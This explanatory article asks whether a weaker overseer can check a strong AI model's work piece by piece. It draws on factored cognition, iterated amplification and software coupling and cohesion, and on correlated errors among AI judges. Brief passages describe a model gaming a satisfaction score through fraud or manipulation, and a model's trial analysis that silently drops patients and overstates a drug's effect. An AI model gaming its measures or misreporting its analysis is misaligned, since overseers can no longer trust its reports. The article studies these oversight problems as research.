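# Factored cognition and modular design: can a weaker overseer check a stronger model's work piece by piece?

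## What are factored cognition, coupling and cohesion?

Factored cognition is the practice of doing or checking a hard task as many small subtasks, where whoever handles one subtask knows little about the others. The name comes from *Factored Cognition*, a research project that the non-profit Ought presented in 2018 as a contribution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Coupling and cohesion are terms from software design that programmers have used since the 1970s to decide where to divide a program. Coupling is how much one part of a program depends on what is inside other parts, and cohesion is how far everything inside one part serves a single purpose.

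Factored cognition and modular design both deal with work too large for one person to think about all at once. In factored cognition, that work may be a strong AI model's answer to a hard question, and the overseer is the person or weaker model that has to judge the answer.

### Work that is too hard or too long to judge

Developers commonly train an AI model by scoring what it does, which requires a way to tell good work from bad. A program can score a game of Go because the rules determine who won, and a person can score labels on photographs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No one person can do such a task or take in enough of the situation to judge how well a model has done it, and the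 results can take years to appear. Developers could instead use a measure that is easy to collect, but a model may learn to raise the measure without doing the job. For example, a model scored on how satisfied users say they are may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

A task can be too hard for an overseer to evaluate for various reasons. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions highly technical material such as machine code, systems as complicated as a corporate network, the many thousands of numbers inside a neural network, and delayed effects, such as those of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

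The quantity of AI work is a separate difficulty. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect it to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer's workload depends on the number of lines. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

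The obvious remedy is to have AI do more of the reading, but so far there is little evidence that this helps. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company and found no link between using AI to review code and having less trouble keeping up with it. This finding is only correlational. Perhaps the people furthest behind were also the quickest to try AI review, in which case the tools may help more than the survey suggests.

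Scalable oversight is the general name for methods of judging AI work that is too hard or too long for the overseer to judge unaided. Definitions differ in emphasis. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2016 definition by Amodei and co-authors, which concerns making good use of limited human oversight, and a 2022 definition by Bowman and co-authors, which concerns supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, so the overseer could itself be a model. Much of this is still research, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such a method in production.

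### Ought's thought experiment

Factored cognition is one of the older proposals for scalable oversight. Ought introduces it with a thought experiment about the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could look up facts, do calculations and weigh some considerations. But if you had never studied particle physics, you could not learn enough in that time to describe a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry.

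Now suppose that during your 15 minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. The copies are as capable and motivated as you are, and each also has only 15 minutes, but they run so fast that you see every answer immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. Suppose next that each copy has 100 assistants of its own, and each of those has another 100. Two levels make 10,100 assistants. Three levels make just over a million, who together do about 126 working years of 2,000 hours each, although nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes. Ought asks what such a group could do, and which tasks it could not do however many levels it had.

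In a talk in May 2018, Ought described how different people could stand in for the copies. Each person gets a workspace containing one question. They can answer it, make notes, or ask sub-questions, and every sub-question goes to someone else in a fresh workspace. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. A question can include a pointer, a reference to something too big to copy out. For example, one person can ask another why a character in a novel crashed the car, and include a pointer to the book instead of its full text.

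Someone who has to multiply 47 by 36 can ask one person for 47 times 30 and another for 47 times 6, then add their answers, 1,410 and 282, to get 1,692. Neither helper needs to know about the other or what the total is for. The two sub-questions and the rule that their answers should be added together form a decomposition of the task. Recombination is the step that turns the subtask answers into an answer to the whole, which here is the addition.

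Few interesting questions divide so neatly. Ought pointed out that a system of workspaces can in principle run any algorithm, so if it fails to solve a problem, the reason is that people working in short, separate stretches cannot come up with the right procedure.

### Why the subtasks should be small and nearly free of context

Ought wanted to use machine learning for deliberation, the thinking people do when they weigh up an open question. Unlike Go, deliberation has no clear objective and no records of people doing it to learn from, and most of it happens in people's heads. The only concrete way Ought knew to get training data was to have people think in explicit actions within narrow contexts, and to record those actions.

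Isolating each question matters here as much as keeping it small. A person who works on one problem for a month builds up hunches and half-remembered facts that no recording captures. Someone who sees only a single question for 15 minutes has no time to do that, so a record of what was on the screen and what they did next is nearly a complete example for a model to imitate.

Small steps also give an overseer something to supervise. In a later tutorial, Ought distinguished process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps of the reasoning, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final results. If people have endorsed every step, a bad outcome can only come from a series of steps that each looked acceptable. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour but a much better starting point. It later ran experiments in which people evaluated arguments about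 film reviews one step at a time.

The overseer presumably gains more when individual steps have answers that someone can verify on the spot. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods for making AI agents reliable, reports that results in mathematical reasoning favour supervising intermediate steps when those steps have such answers. In open-ended work, the steps often do not have them.

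### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification turns the thought experiment into a way of training a model. Christiano and colleagues begin with a human expert and an untrained model. The expert takes a question, asks the model a series of sub-questions, and combines its replies into an answer. The model then trains to produce that answer by itself. At first its replies are useless, so it can learn only what the expert can answer alone. The expert can then use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those too, so the pair can always answer slightly harder questions than the model alone. If all goes well, the final model approximates a very large team of copies of the expert, though it need not work through the pieces as the team would, because the decomposition serves only to make training data. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as working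 out where an item ends up after dozens of repetitions of the same shuffle, and the model learned them almost as fast as one that trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-coded algorithm, not a person, broke up the questions, and they say that their experiments do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

For real tasks, they offered an argument instead. Someone comparing two designs for a public transit system could ask separately about each design's usefulness, costs and risks, and divide those questions further. Human organisations often do much better than individuals by working in roughly this way. The division doesn't have to be good, because the model can learn from sub-answers that improve the final answer only a little. A poor division can therefore be enough for training, but checking requires a better one. If the sub-questions left out the disruption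 caused by construction, answering them might still improve the comparison, but an overseer who had confirmed every answer would not know that the comparison was right.

Leike and colleagues proposed a closely related method, recursive reward modelling, in the same year. In this method, models that have learned narrower tasks help the user evaluate the next model. For example, a model that summarises plots and checks grammar might help someone judge a novel that another model has written.

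### Modules, interfaces, coupling and cohesion

Software designers had a more practical reason for dividing things up, which was to reduce the cost of writing and repairing programs. *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) set out ideas that Larry Constantine had worked on for nearly ten years. He had observed that the programs that were easiest to build and change consisted of simple, independent pieces. The paper explains this by arguing that people solve problems in general faster when they can consider the pieces separately, and have the most difficulty when they must consider everything at once.

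A module is a part of a program that people design, write and test as a unit. In the 1974 paper, it is a named sequence of program statements that other parts can call. The shop might have a module that calculates delivery charges, which its programmer can test on made-up parcels before the rest of the shop exists.

An interface is everything about one part that another part may use or assume. For example, a delivery module takes a weight and a postcode and returns a price. Whoever writes the checkout page needs to know this, but not the courier's table of rates.

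Coupling is the degree to which a part depends on what lies behind the interfaces of the others. If the checkout page passes the weight and postcode to the delivery module, the coupling is low. If the delivery module instead reads the shopping basket's private records to find the weight, the coupling is high, and a programmer who changes those records from grams to kilograms will make the delivery charges wrong without touching the delivery module. Stevens and colleagues wanted connections to be few and simple so that changes and errors would have fewer paths to spread along and a reader could understand one module without consulting the rest. They did not expect to eliminate coupling, since modules must pass each other some data to form a single system.

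Cohesion is how closely the parts of a module are related to each other. A module that only calculates delivery charges has high cohesion. One that calculates delivery charges, sends out the newsletter and resizes the product photographs has low cohesion, and anyone who wants to vouch for it has to understand three unrelated jobs. The 1974 paper treats coupling and cohesion as connected, because putting closely related things in one module leaves fewer relationships between modules. The theory grew much more detailed, with ranked types of both coupling and cohesion.

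Designers want low coupling and high cohesion because these make a program easier to understand and change. An overseer wants to tell whether one part is right by looking at it alone, which may be a different goal, even in the shop example. Someone who sees only the delivery module can confirm that a two-kilogram parcel gets the two-kilogram price, but not whether the weights that reach the module include the packaging. That depends on another part of the program, which the interface hides. When a strong model has answered the subtasks of a hard question, do the designers' criteria also show which answers a weaker overseer can check alone?

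## How do software designers decide where to divide a program?

Software designers try to divide a program where its parts affect each other least. Much of the advice on how to find these places dates from the 1960s and 1970s.

### Simon's watchmakers

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, asked why so many complicated things, from cells to governments, are made of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers phoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds groups of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the group he is assembling.

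Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone rings each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 44 in a million by Simon's figures. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each takes only ten steps, and he gets through ten steps undisturbed about nine times out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption and Hora about five, and concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation from the same assumptions gives about 2,000 rather than Simon's rough 4,000, which is still large enough to explain why Tempus loses his shop.

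Another of Simon's examples is closer to the overseer's problem. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, in about 50 tries each, or 500 in all. Both safes have ten separate dials, but the faulty one is easy to open because the thief can tell that one dial is right before setting the others.

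Most systems cannot be divided into fully independent parts. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside each part. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. A matrix can list the rate of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, which is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that do not touch. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures in the building. In general, each part of a nearly decomposable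 system behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on the aggregate behaviour of the others.

Simon noted that very few conceivable systems have this structure, although it is common in nature. Programmers, unlike physicists, can choose where to put the boundaries between parts.

### Parnas's two versions of one program

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing the same small program. The program indexes lines of text. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, which turns "cats chase mice" into "chase mice cats" and then "mice cats chase". It then prints every version of every line, including the original, in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a line under any of its words.

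The conventional division follows the stages of processing. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each memory word. A shifting module makes a table of where each shifted line starts, an alphabetising module makes a sorted version of that table, and an output module prints the result. A control module runs the other four in order. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program roughly like this. Each module is small and has a clear job, but the modules work directly on the same stored characters and tables, so anyone writing one has to know exactly how the others lay out their data.

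Parnas's alternative starts from a list of design decisions that are difficult or are likely to change, and each module hides one of them from the rest. He called this criterion information hiding. For example, a line-storage module contains everything that depends on how the text is stored in memory. Other modules get text only by calling it, perhaps to obtain the third character of the second word of line seven. The shifting module handles similar calls for the shifted lines, and the rest of the program works the same way whether that module keeps a table or works out each character on demand.

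He then listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change.

| Decision that changes | Modules to change if the division follows processing stages | Modules to change if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All of them | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a memory word | All of them | Line storage |
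| Keeping a table of shifts instead of storing the shifted lines | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
| Sorting everything once, before printing | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

Suppose the text grows too large for memory and the programmer decides to keep part of it on a disk. In the version divided by processing stage, the modules all look for characters at particular places in memory, so the programmer has to revise them all. In the version where each module hides a design decision from the others, the programmer only has to rewrite the line-storage module, because calls to it will return the same characters as before.

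Parnas pointed out that both versions could use the same algorithms and even produce identical running code. They differ in what a person has to know to write, change or understand one part. So when an overseer cannot judge a piece by itself, the problem may be how the work was divided rather than the work itself.

The evidence for this was modest. A good programmer could write the index program in a week or two, and Parnas treated it as a large project only for illustration. Students had successfully built the version with hidden decisions in class. He thought this version was easier to understand, but called that a subjective judgement. He also admitted a design error. His specification fixed the order in which the shifting module supplies the shifted lines, although the other modules could have worked without that information. This ruled out a design in which the shifting module supplies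 the lines already in alphabetical order, leaving no work for the alphabetising module.

### Grading the connections and the modules

Parnas proposed a way to look for good divisions, and two years later Stevens and colleagues proposed ways to grade them. They identified three things that raise coupling: a complicated interface, a connection to something inside a module rather than to the whole module, and passing instructions where data would do. Later textbooks turned these factors into a ranked list, usually ordered from worst to best as content, common, control, stamp and data coupling.

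In content coupling, one module uses or alters the inside of another. In an example from the 1974 paper, a module that reads a line from a terminal gets the terminal's address from a variable inside the module that reads commands. This works until someone adds a module that changes the address to read data from a different terminal. The command module may then read from the wrong terminal, even though its own code hasn't changed. Passing the address to the line-reading module as an input avoids this problem.

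In common coupling, several modules share an area of data that any of them can change. Stevens and colleagues counted the paths along which an error could travel through this data. If *M* modules share *N* items, each item connects every module to every other, so there are *N* × *M* × (*M* − 1) paths. Three modules that share 25 variables therefore have 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 paths, even if most of the variables matter to only one of them.

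Control coupling means that one module passes another a switch that determines how it does its job, such as whether to return a command as typed or already broken into parts. Stevens and colleagues would replace the receiving module with two simpler ones. In stamp coupling, a module receives a whole record when it needs only one field, as when a checkout page sends a customer's entire file to a module that needs the postcode. In data coupling, a module receives only the data it needs, as when a square-root module takes a number and returns a number.

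The scale of cohesion does appear in the 1974 paper, with six levels from worst to best.

| Cohesion | Why the contents are together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidental | For no meaningful reason | Four unrelated instructions that happened to recur in several places |
| Logical | They do the same general kind of work | Edit all data |
| Temporal | They run at the same time | Everything the program does when it starts |
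| Communicational | They use the same data | Print and punch the output file |
| Sequential | The output of one is the input of the next | Read the next transaction and update the master file |
| Functional | They all serve a single purpose | Compute a square root |

Later lists add procedural cohesion, for steps that always run in a certain order, between temporal and communicational cohesion. Coincidental and logical cohesion are much worse than the other levels, and functional cohesion is much better. In the coincidental example, one of the four instructions reads a punched card. If one part of the program later needs to read a tape instead, a programmer who changes the shared module will break it for every other part that uses it. The square-root module is unlikely to have this problem, because every part that uses it needs a square root.

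Sequential cohesion often results from turning the boxes of a flowchart into modules, the habit Parnas criticised. Such a module may do several jobs, or only part of one. Stevens and colleagues suggest describing each module in one sentence. If the sentence needs a comma or a second verb, the module probably has more than one function.

A module can apparently do well on both scales and still be hard to check alone. Stevens and colleagues describe one that returns zero and one alternately. It has a single purpose and a very simple interface, and someone who tested it alone would find nothing wrong, because its code contains no mistake. But if several modules use it, each must call it an even number of times before another module uses it, or the next one will start with the wrong value. The paper calls such a module dependable but unpredictable, since the same call can give different results.

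According to the IEEE Computer Society, the 1974 paper drew more reprint requests than any other in its journal's history. But its ideas were based on Constantine's observations, and according to a footnote, IBM had not formally tested the method. Researchers have since tested whether measures of this kind predict faults.

### Counting dependencies

The coupling scale rates one connection at a time, but a change can spread through several. If module A depends on B, and B depends on C, a change to C may force a change to B and then to A. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) presents a way to count these indirect effects.

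The analyst first draws up a dependency matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each module. An entry is 1 if the module in that row depends directly on the module in that column, and 0 otherwise. If *M* is this matrix, then *M*² shows which modules are connected by a path of two steps, *M*³ by a path of three, and so on. The analyst adds these matrices together, includes a path of length zero from each module to itself, and replaces every positive number with 1 to get the visibility matrix. Propagation cost is the fraction of entries in the visibility matrix that are 1. This is the share of ordered pairs of modules, self-pairs included, in which the first module depends on the second directly or indirectly.

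Take five modules in a chain, where A depends on B, B on C, C on D, and D on E. Their visibility matrix is:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are 15 ones among 25 entries, so the propagation cost is 60%. Now suppose instead that A, B, C and D each depend only on E, a shared interface. Their rows have two ones each and E's row has one, which makes 9 of 25, or 36%. Both arrangements have four direct dependencies, so they would score the same on a count of direct links. If E also comes to depend on A, the chain becomes a ring in which everything depends on everything else, and its propagation cost rises to 100%, while that of the shared-interface arrangement rises only to 52%.

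Propagation cost can be read as the average share of the system that a change to a randomly chosen module might affect. The average can hide differences between modules. With the shared interface, a change to A, B, C or D affects no other module, but a change to E may affect all five. An overseer with time to check only one module should presumably choose E. The measure also treats every dependency as equally strong, so it loses the distinction between thick and thin walls that Simon's matrix of heat flows preserved.

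A count of direct links can miss much of how a program's files depend on one another. Baldwin and colleagues compared an early version of the Mozilla web browser with a large commercial system. The two programs scored similarly on a standard measure of direct coupling, at 5.39 and 4.86. But 33% of Mozilla's files belonged to a single group in which every file depended, directly or indirectly, on every other. The largest such group in the commercial system held 3.5% of the files. How the programmers had arranged files in folders did not reveal this. In a non-random sample of 1,286 releases of 17 applications, most releases had one dominant group of this kind, and its files were often scattered across different modules.

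### What it costs to separate things

Designers leave some dependencies in place because removing them takes work. In *Downside of Design as Increasing Cohesion & Reducing Coupling*, Beck advises programmers to balance the cost of coupling against the cost of decoupling, and to consider removing only the coupling that makes the software more expensive or will do so later. They have to guess which coupling that is because they don't know what will change. One reader replied that increasing cohesion and reducing coupling usually produces more and smaller modules, and another that it means more tasks and more advance planning.

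Separation can also slow a program down. In Parnas's version with hidden decisions, the program has to call another module repeatedly to fetch characters, and he proposed a special tool to avoid the delay. Stevens and colleagues were less worried, since programmers' time was becoming more expensive than computers' time. But they did want designers to stop dividing at some point. A module is probably small enough when no part of it would be useful alone and a reader can grasp all of it at once, which seldom means more than a page or two of code. They advised reviewing any module with fewer than five statements, because it may not do a complete job.

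Removing dependencies can also make code harder to read, which may be the more serious drawback for an overseer. In *modularity in software*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Jackson (2026) gives the example of a blog where the code for posts depends on the code for comments. A programmer can uncouple the two by adding minimal interfaces and a factory, a separate module that creates the comments, but Jackson finds the resulting code much harder to read. An overseer who judged the two designs by their coupling alone might well choose the one that is harder to check.

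### When purposes and modules do not match

Jackson's slides describe two ways a program's modules can fail to match its purposes. In conflation, one module serves several purposes, and in fragmentation, one purpose is spread over several modules. In *Beyond Objects*, Jackson (2026) blames both on object-oriented programming, the style that has shaped most software for decades. Programmers using this style tend to make a module for each kind of thing in the world, such as users or restaurants, and assign every computation to one of those modules.

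Most computations involve more than one thing, which makes it hard to decide where their code belongs. Jackson (2026), in *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, gives the example of booking a table. The code could go with the user, the time slot or the reservation, but whichever the programmer picks, the others will need to be involved. The module for users also fills up with passwords, email addresses and profile pictures, which have little to do with each other. In a blogging program that Jackson examines, a reader's list of favourite articles is kept with the code for users, but the number of times readers have marked an article as a favourite is kept with the code for articles.

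The cohesion scale should catch conflation, but it can miss fragmentation, because each fragment may serve only part of a single purpose. Making the modules smaller does not necessarily help either. Jackson cites the bank Monzo, whose software consists of more than 1,500 services with 9,300 dependencies between them.

Jackson argues that AI models write code in the same style and so repeat the same mistakes. As an alternative, *What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) proposes building programs from "concepts" and "synchronizations". A concept is a service with one purpose that a user would recognise, such as commenting, upvoting or checking passwords. It contains everything needed for that purpose and never refers to another concept. The commenting concept, for example, does not specify what people are commenting on, so it would work equally well for blog posts or products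 in a shop.

Synchronizations are short rules that connect the concepts. Under each rule, when certain actions happen and certain conditions hold, other actions follow. One rule might be that when someone deletes a post, the program deletes its comments too. A reader can find out what happens to the comments by looking for that rule instead of tracing calls through several modules. MIT EECS's *MIT researchers propose a new model for legible, modular software*, the university's own account of the work, gives the example of a "share" button, whose code is normally scattered among the parts that handle posts, notifications and user accounts.

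Meng and Jackson tried their proposal on a blogging application that they call realistic but small. Jackson reports that a language model wrote all the concepts in a single attempt, while the synchronizations took several rounds. He thinks this is because concepts are familiar and much the same everywhere, whereas synchronizations are specific to each application. The concepts may be easy to check for the same reason, but many of the possible errors will then be in the synchronizations that join them.

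### Security and other concerns that belong everywhere

Some requirements, such as security and error handling, do not fit within any one module. Programmers call these cross-cutting concerns. If every module contains its own security checks, the security code is scattered across the program and mixed with the code for each module's main purpose.

Aspect-oriented programming, introduced by Kiczales and co-authors in 1997, is one of several remedies Jackson lists for conflation. A programmer writes the security check once and specifies where it applies, and a tool inserts it in those places. This keeps the check out of the modules' source code, but someone reading a module won't see that the check runs inside it. Another solution is to use a synchronization, a rule that can state the security condition explicitly, outside the concepts it protects.

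Under both methods, security depends on more than one part. Meng and Jackson explain that the password concept can guarantee that a user who types the wrong password will not get in, but not that only the author of a post can delete it, because this depends on passwords, posts and the rules that connect them. If a programmer later adds another rule that deletes posts and forgets to require that the person asking is the author, strangers will be able to delete other people's posts even though both concepts still work as specified.

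## How far does dividing a question resemble dividing a program?

Rafael Harth's *Hiding Complexity* (2020) uses software design to explain what makes a good subtask in factored cognition. People can make progress on a hard problem by thinking about it for an hour or by solving a well-defined part of it. Harth proposed that the difference is that a well-defined part has a short solution, where "solution" means whatever someone needs to know about the part to solve the whole problem.

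A chess player who studies a position for an hour will have thoughts about many possible moves, and she probably can't summarise them in a few words. But if she asks only how good it would be to move her bishop to e5, and finds that her opponent could then checkmate her in four turns, she can answer "Be5 is terrible" and forget the moves that led her to that answer.

### Harth's software project

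Harth then imagined a company that needs a program of 900,000 lines. If an amateur can write 50 bug-free lines an hour, the program should take 18,000 hours, or six weeks for a hundred people working 30 hours a week. Harth thought this estimate was too low by at least a factor of 20, because every line becomes harder to write as the project around it grows.

Now suppose the project divides into three parts of 300,000 lines with simple interfaces between them. Each team can work from short descriptions of what the other two parts do, so its job is only slightly harder than a separate project of that size. Harth judged a decomposition by how much complexity it hides from people in this way. He admitted that real projects seldom divide so well, and that finding the division is part of the work.

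In a later essay, Harth applied the same idea to checking a proof. The proof has to show that repeating a certain operation on lists of seven numbers will never turn every list into zeros. It finds a non-zero list that the operation only multiplies by α, where α = (λ + ½)² + ¾ and λ is a number from an earlier step. Since α is positive, repeating the operation cannot reduce that list to zeros. Harth first divided the proof into seven claims, in the order of the calculation. He preferred a version with three, one of which was that a positive α exists. Someone checking the last step then needs to know only that α is positive, and nobody has to look at the formula unless someone disputes it.

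### Objections and replies

One reader objected that good decompositions depend entirely on the problem. Their example was a pizza chain's mobile app, where the work seems to divide into an iPhone app, an Android app and a connection to the existing ordering system. But if the Android team ignores what the iPhone team is doing, its job gets harder, because it can't copy the design. Harth agreed that the analogy with software was imperfect, because a software team that knows exactly what a part should do still has to write it, whereas someone thinking through a problem has finished with a part once they know the answer. He maintained that the rest of the problem complicates each part in the same way in both cases. He had also come to think that good decomposition depends less on the subject than he once believed, though he said he had no strong evidence.

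The objection has some force for an overseer, because Harth's criterion helps people compare decompositions they already have but does not show them where to divide. Overseers also often don't understand the problem well, and Harth later added that his criterion assumes a bird's-eye view of the problem and so is better suited to people who already understand it.

Another reader questioned whether short solutions matter. Suppose a task is to produce two long strings of ones and zeros and mark where they differ. It seems reasonable to produce each string separately, even though both solutions are long, because combining them is easy. Harth replied that one person could do the first half of the comparison and another the second half, which would make each solution half as long, but he conceded that his essay might not be quite right. The reader preferred to judge a decomposition by the total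 work it takes, including writing the questions and anything people repeat. This may be the better measure for an overseer, who has to read the questions as well as the answers.

Steve Byrnes had a more basic doubt. He compared understanding to a team meeting where someone sits quietly until a colleague suggests an idea, then speaks up to say that they tried it last week and it failed. In factored cognition, he wrote, "you show up at the meeting, present a report, and then leave". Harth had reached similar conclusions, but replied that a problem with factored cognition might still be solvable. He later described a related difficulty. Someone working on a sub-question may find something that matters more to the whole task than to that sub-question, and it will be lost if they pass on only the answer.

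### Matching the terms

The software terms have fairly close counterparts in factored cognition. Suppose a town wants to decide whether to build a bridge.

| Software design | Factored cognition | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Module | Subtask | Estimating the price of the steel |
| Interface | The subtask's question and answer | "What would the steel cost?" and "£2 million" |
| High cohesion | A subtask that asks one thing, of one kind of knowledge | Asking about the steel alone, and not also whether residents want a bridge |
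| Low coupling | A subtask that someone can judge with little knowledge of the others | Checking the steel price without reading the traffic forecast |
| The code that calls the modules and uses their results | Recombination | Weighing the costs against the benefits |

Interfaces are harder to get right in ordinary language than in code. "£2 million" is a short answer, but whoever adds up the costs needs to know whether it includes delivery and which year's prices it uses. *Conservation of complexity*, an essay on software design, warns that complexity left out of an interface will reappear in users' workarounds and error checks. It recommends interfaces that reflect the complexity of the problem and hide only unnecessary detail. For the same reason, an answer should leave out only what the other subtasks don't need, even when that makes it quite long.

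The two halves of the definition of cohesion can also conflict. "Is this medicine safe in pregnancy?" has a single purpose and would pass the one-sentence test that Stevens and colleagues proposed for modules, but judging the answer may take both a pharmacologist and a statistician. An overseer whose checkers are specialists might therefore divide the question, even though a software designer would have little reason to.

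Coupling has the least exact counterpart, because subtasks can depend on each other in several ways.

### Context dependence, sensitivity and shared error

Context dependence means that someone can't judge a piece correctly without information from outside it. Suppose a contract clause requires delivery "within the Period", and a checker has to decide whether a delivery on day 40 was late. The checker can't tell from the clause alone, because the definition of "the Period" is on another page.

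Sensitivity means that a small error in one subtask's answer changes the answer to the whole question. Suppose a company has debts of £10 million and assets valued at £10.1 million, and we ask whether it could pay everything it owes. If the valuation is 2% too high, the true answer is no. If the assets were valued at £20 million, the same error would make no difference. An overseer who doesn't know which case she is in can't tell how carefully to check the valuation. Some proposals for having AI models argue before an overseer therefore require stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts do not change the conclusion.

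Shared error means that several answers tend to be wrong together because of a common cause. One person might work out how much water a ship needs while another works out how much fuel, both using a British document that gives amounts in gallons. If both assume US gallons, which are smaller, the ship will sail with about 17% too little of each. The two answers will also look consistent, which may reassure the overseer.

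### What a count of references would detect

Programmers usually measure coupling by counting references in the code, such as calls from one module to another. The equivalent for subtasks would be to count how often one question relies on another's answer. This would reveal some context dependence. In the contract, for example, a checker who sees the capital P in "the Period" knows to look for a definition. But if the parties later extended the deadline in a separate letter, nothing in the clause would refer to it, so the count would miss the extension.

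Software researchers have also found that the explicit links between modules don't show every relationship. *An Empirical Study on the Developers' Perception of Software Coupling* (Bavota, Dit and colleagues, 2013) compared four measures of coupling between classes, the modules of a Java program, in three programs. The structural measure counted calls between two classes, giving more weight to calls that pass more data. The others recorded which calls took place while the program ran, which files people tended to change together, and how similar the words were in the classes' names and comments. The researchers asked 12 developers of these programs and 64 other people, mostly students, to rate how strongly pairs of classes were coupled. The comparison of words came closest to their ratings, because some relationships showed up in the vocabulary and not in the calls. *Understanding the Interplay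 between the Logical and Structural Coupling of Software Classes* (Ajienka and Capiluppi) examined 79 open-source projects because programmers often have to change two classes together even though neither refers to the other. An overseer could perhaps look for hidden context dependence by comparing the wording of subtasks, though similar wording does not prove that one depends on the other.

Counting references would show that an error in one answer could reach another, but not whether it would matter. The decompositions for the insolvent company and the one with £20 million have the same subtasks and the same references between them. Whether an error matters depends on how close the numbers are to the point at which the answer changes.

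Parts can share errors even when none of them refers to another. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same missile-defence program without discussing it with one another, then ran every program on a million random tests. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right results more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together.

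Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, when independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were particularly hard or ambiguous. Having the programs vote still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Both experiments show that keeping people or models apart is not enough to make their errors independent. However, everyone was doing the same task, so the results do not show how often people working on different subtasks make related mistakes.

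This matters for checkers too, if an overseer gives the pieces to AI models and trusts them when they agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges, made from five models with two styles of prompt, to pick the better of two responses. They measured how far the judges' errors coincided and converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

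*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

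More capable models may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they improve, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. However, an overseer shouldn't choose checkers for their independence alone. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones. The group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

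### An illustrative example: checking a drug trial

Suppose an AI model analyses a trial in which 5,000 patients received a drug and 5,000 received a placebo, and reports that the drug led to 20% fewer relapses. The model left out everyone who took less than 80% of their pills, which removed 1,000 patients from each group. Of the 4,000 left in each group, 800 relapsed on the drug and 1,000 on the placebo.

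Among the patients the model left out, 400 relapsed in the drug group and 250 in the placebo group, perhaps because people gave up on the drug when it wasn't helping. With everyone included, there were 1,200 relapses on the drug and 1,250 on the placebo, a reduction of only 4%, which could easily be due to chance.

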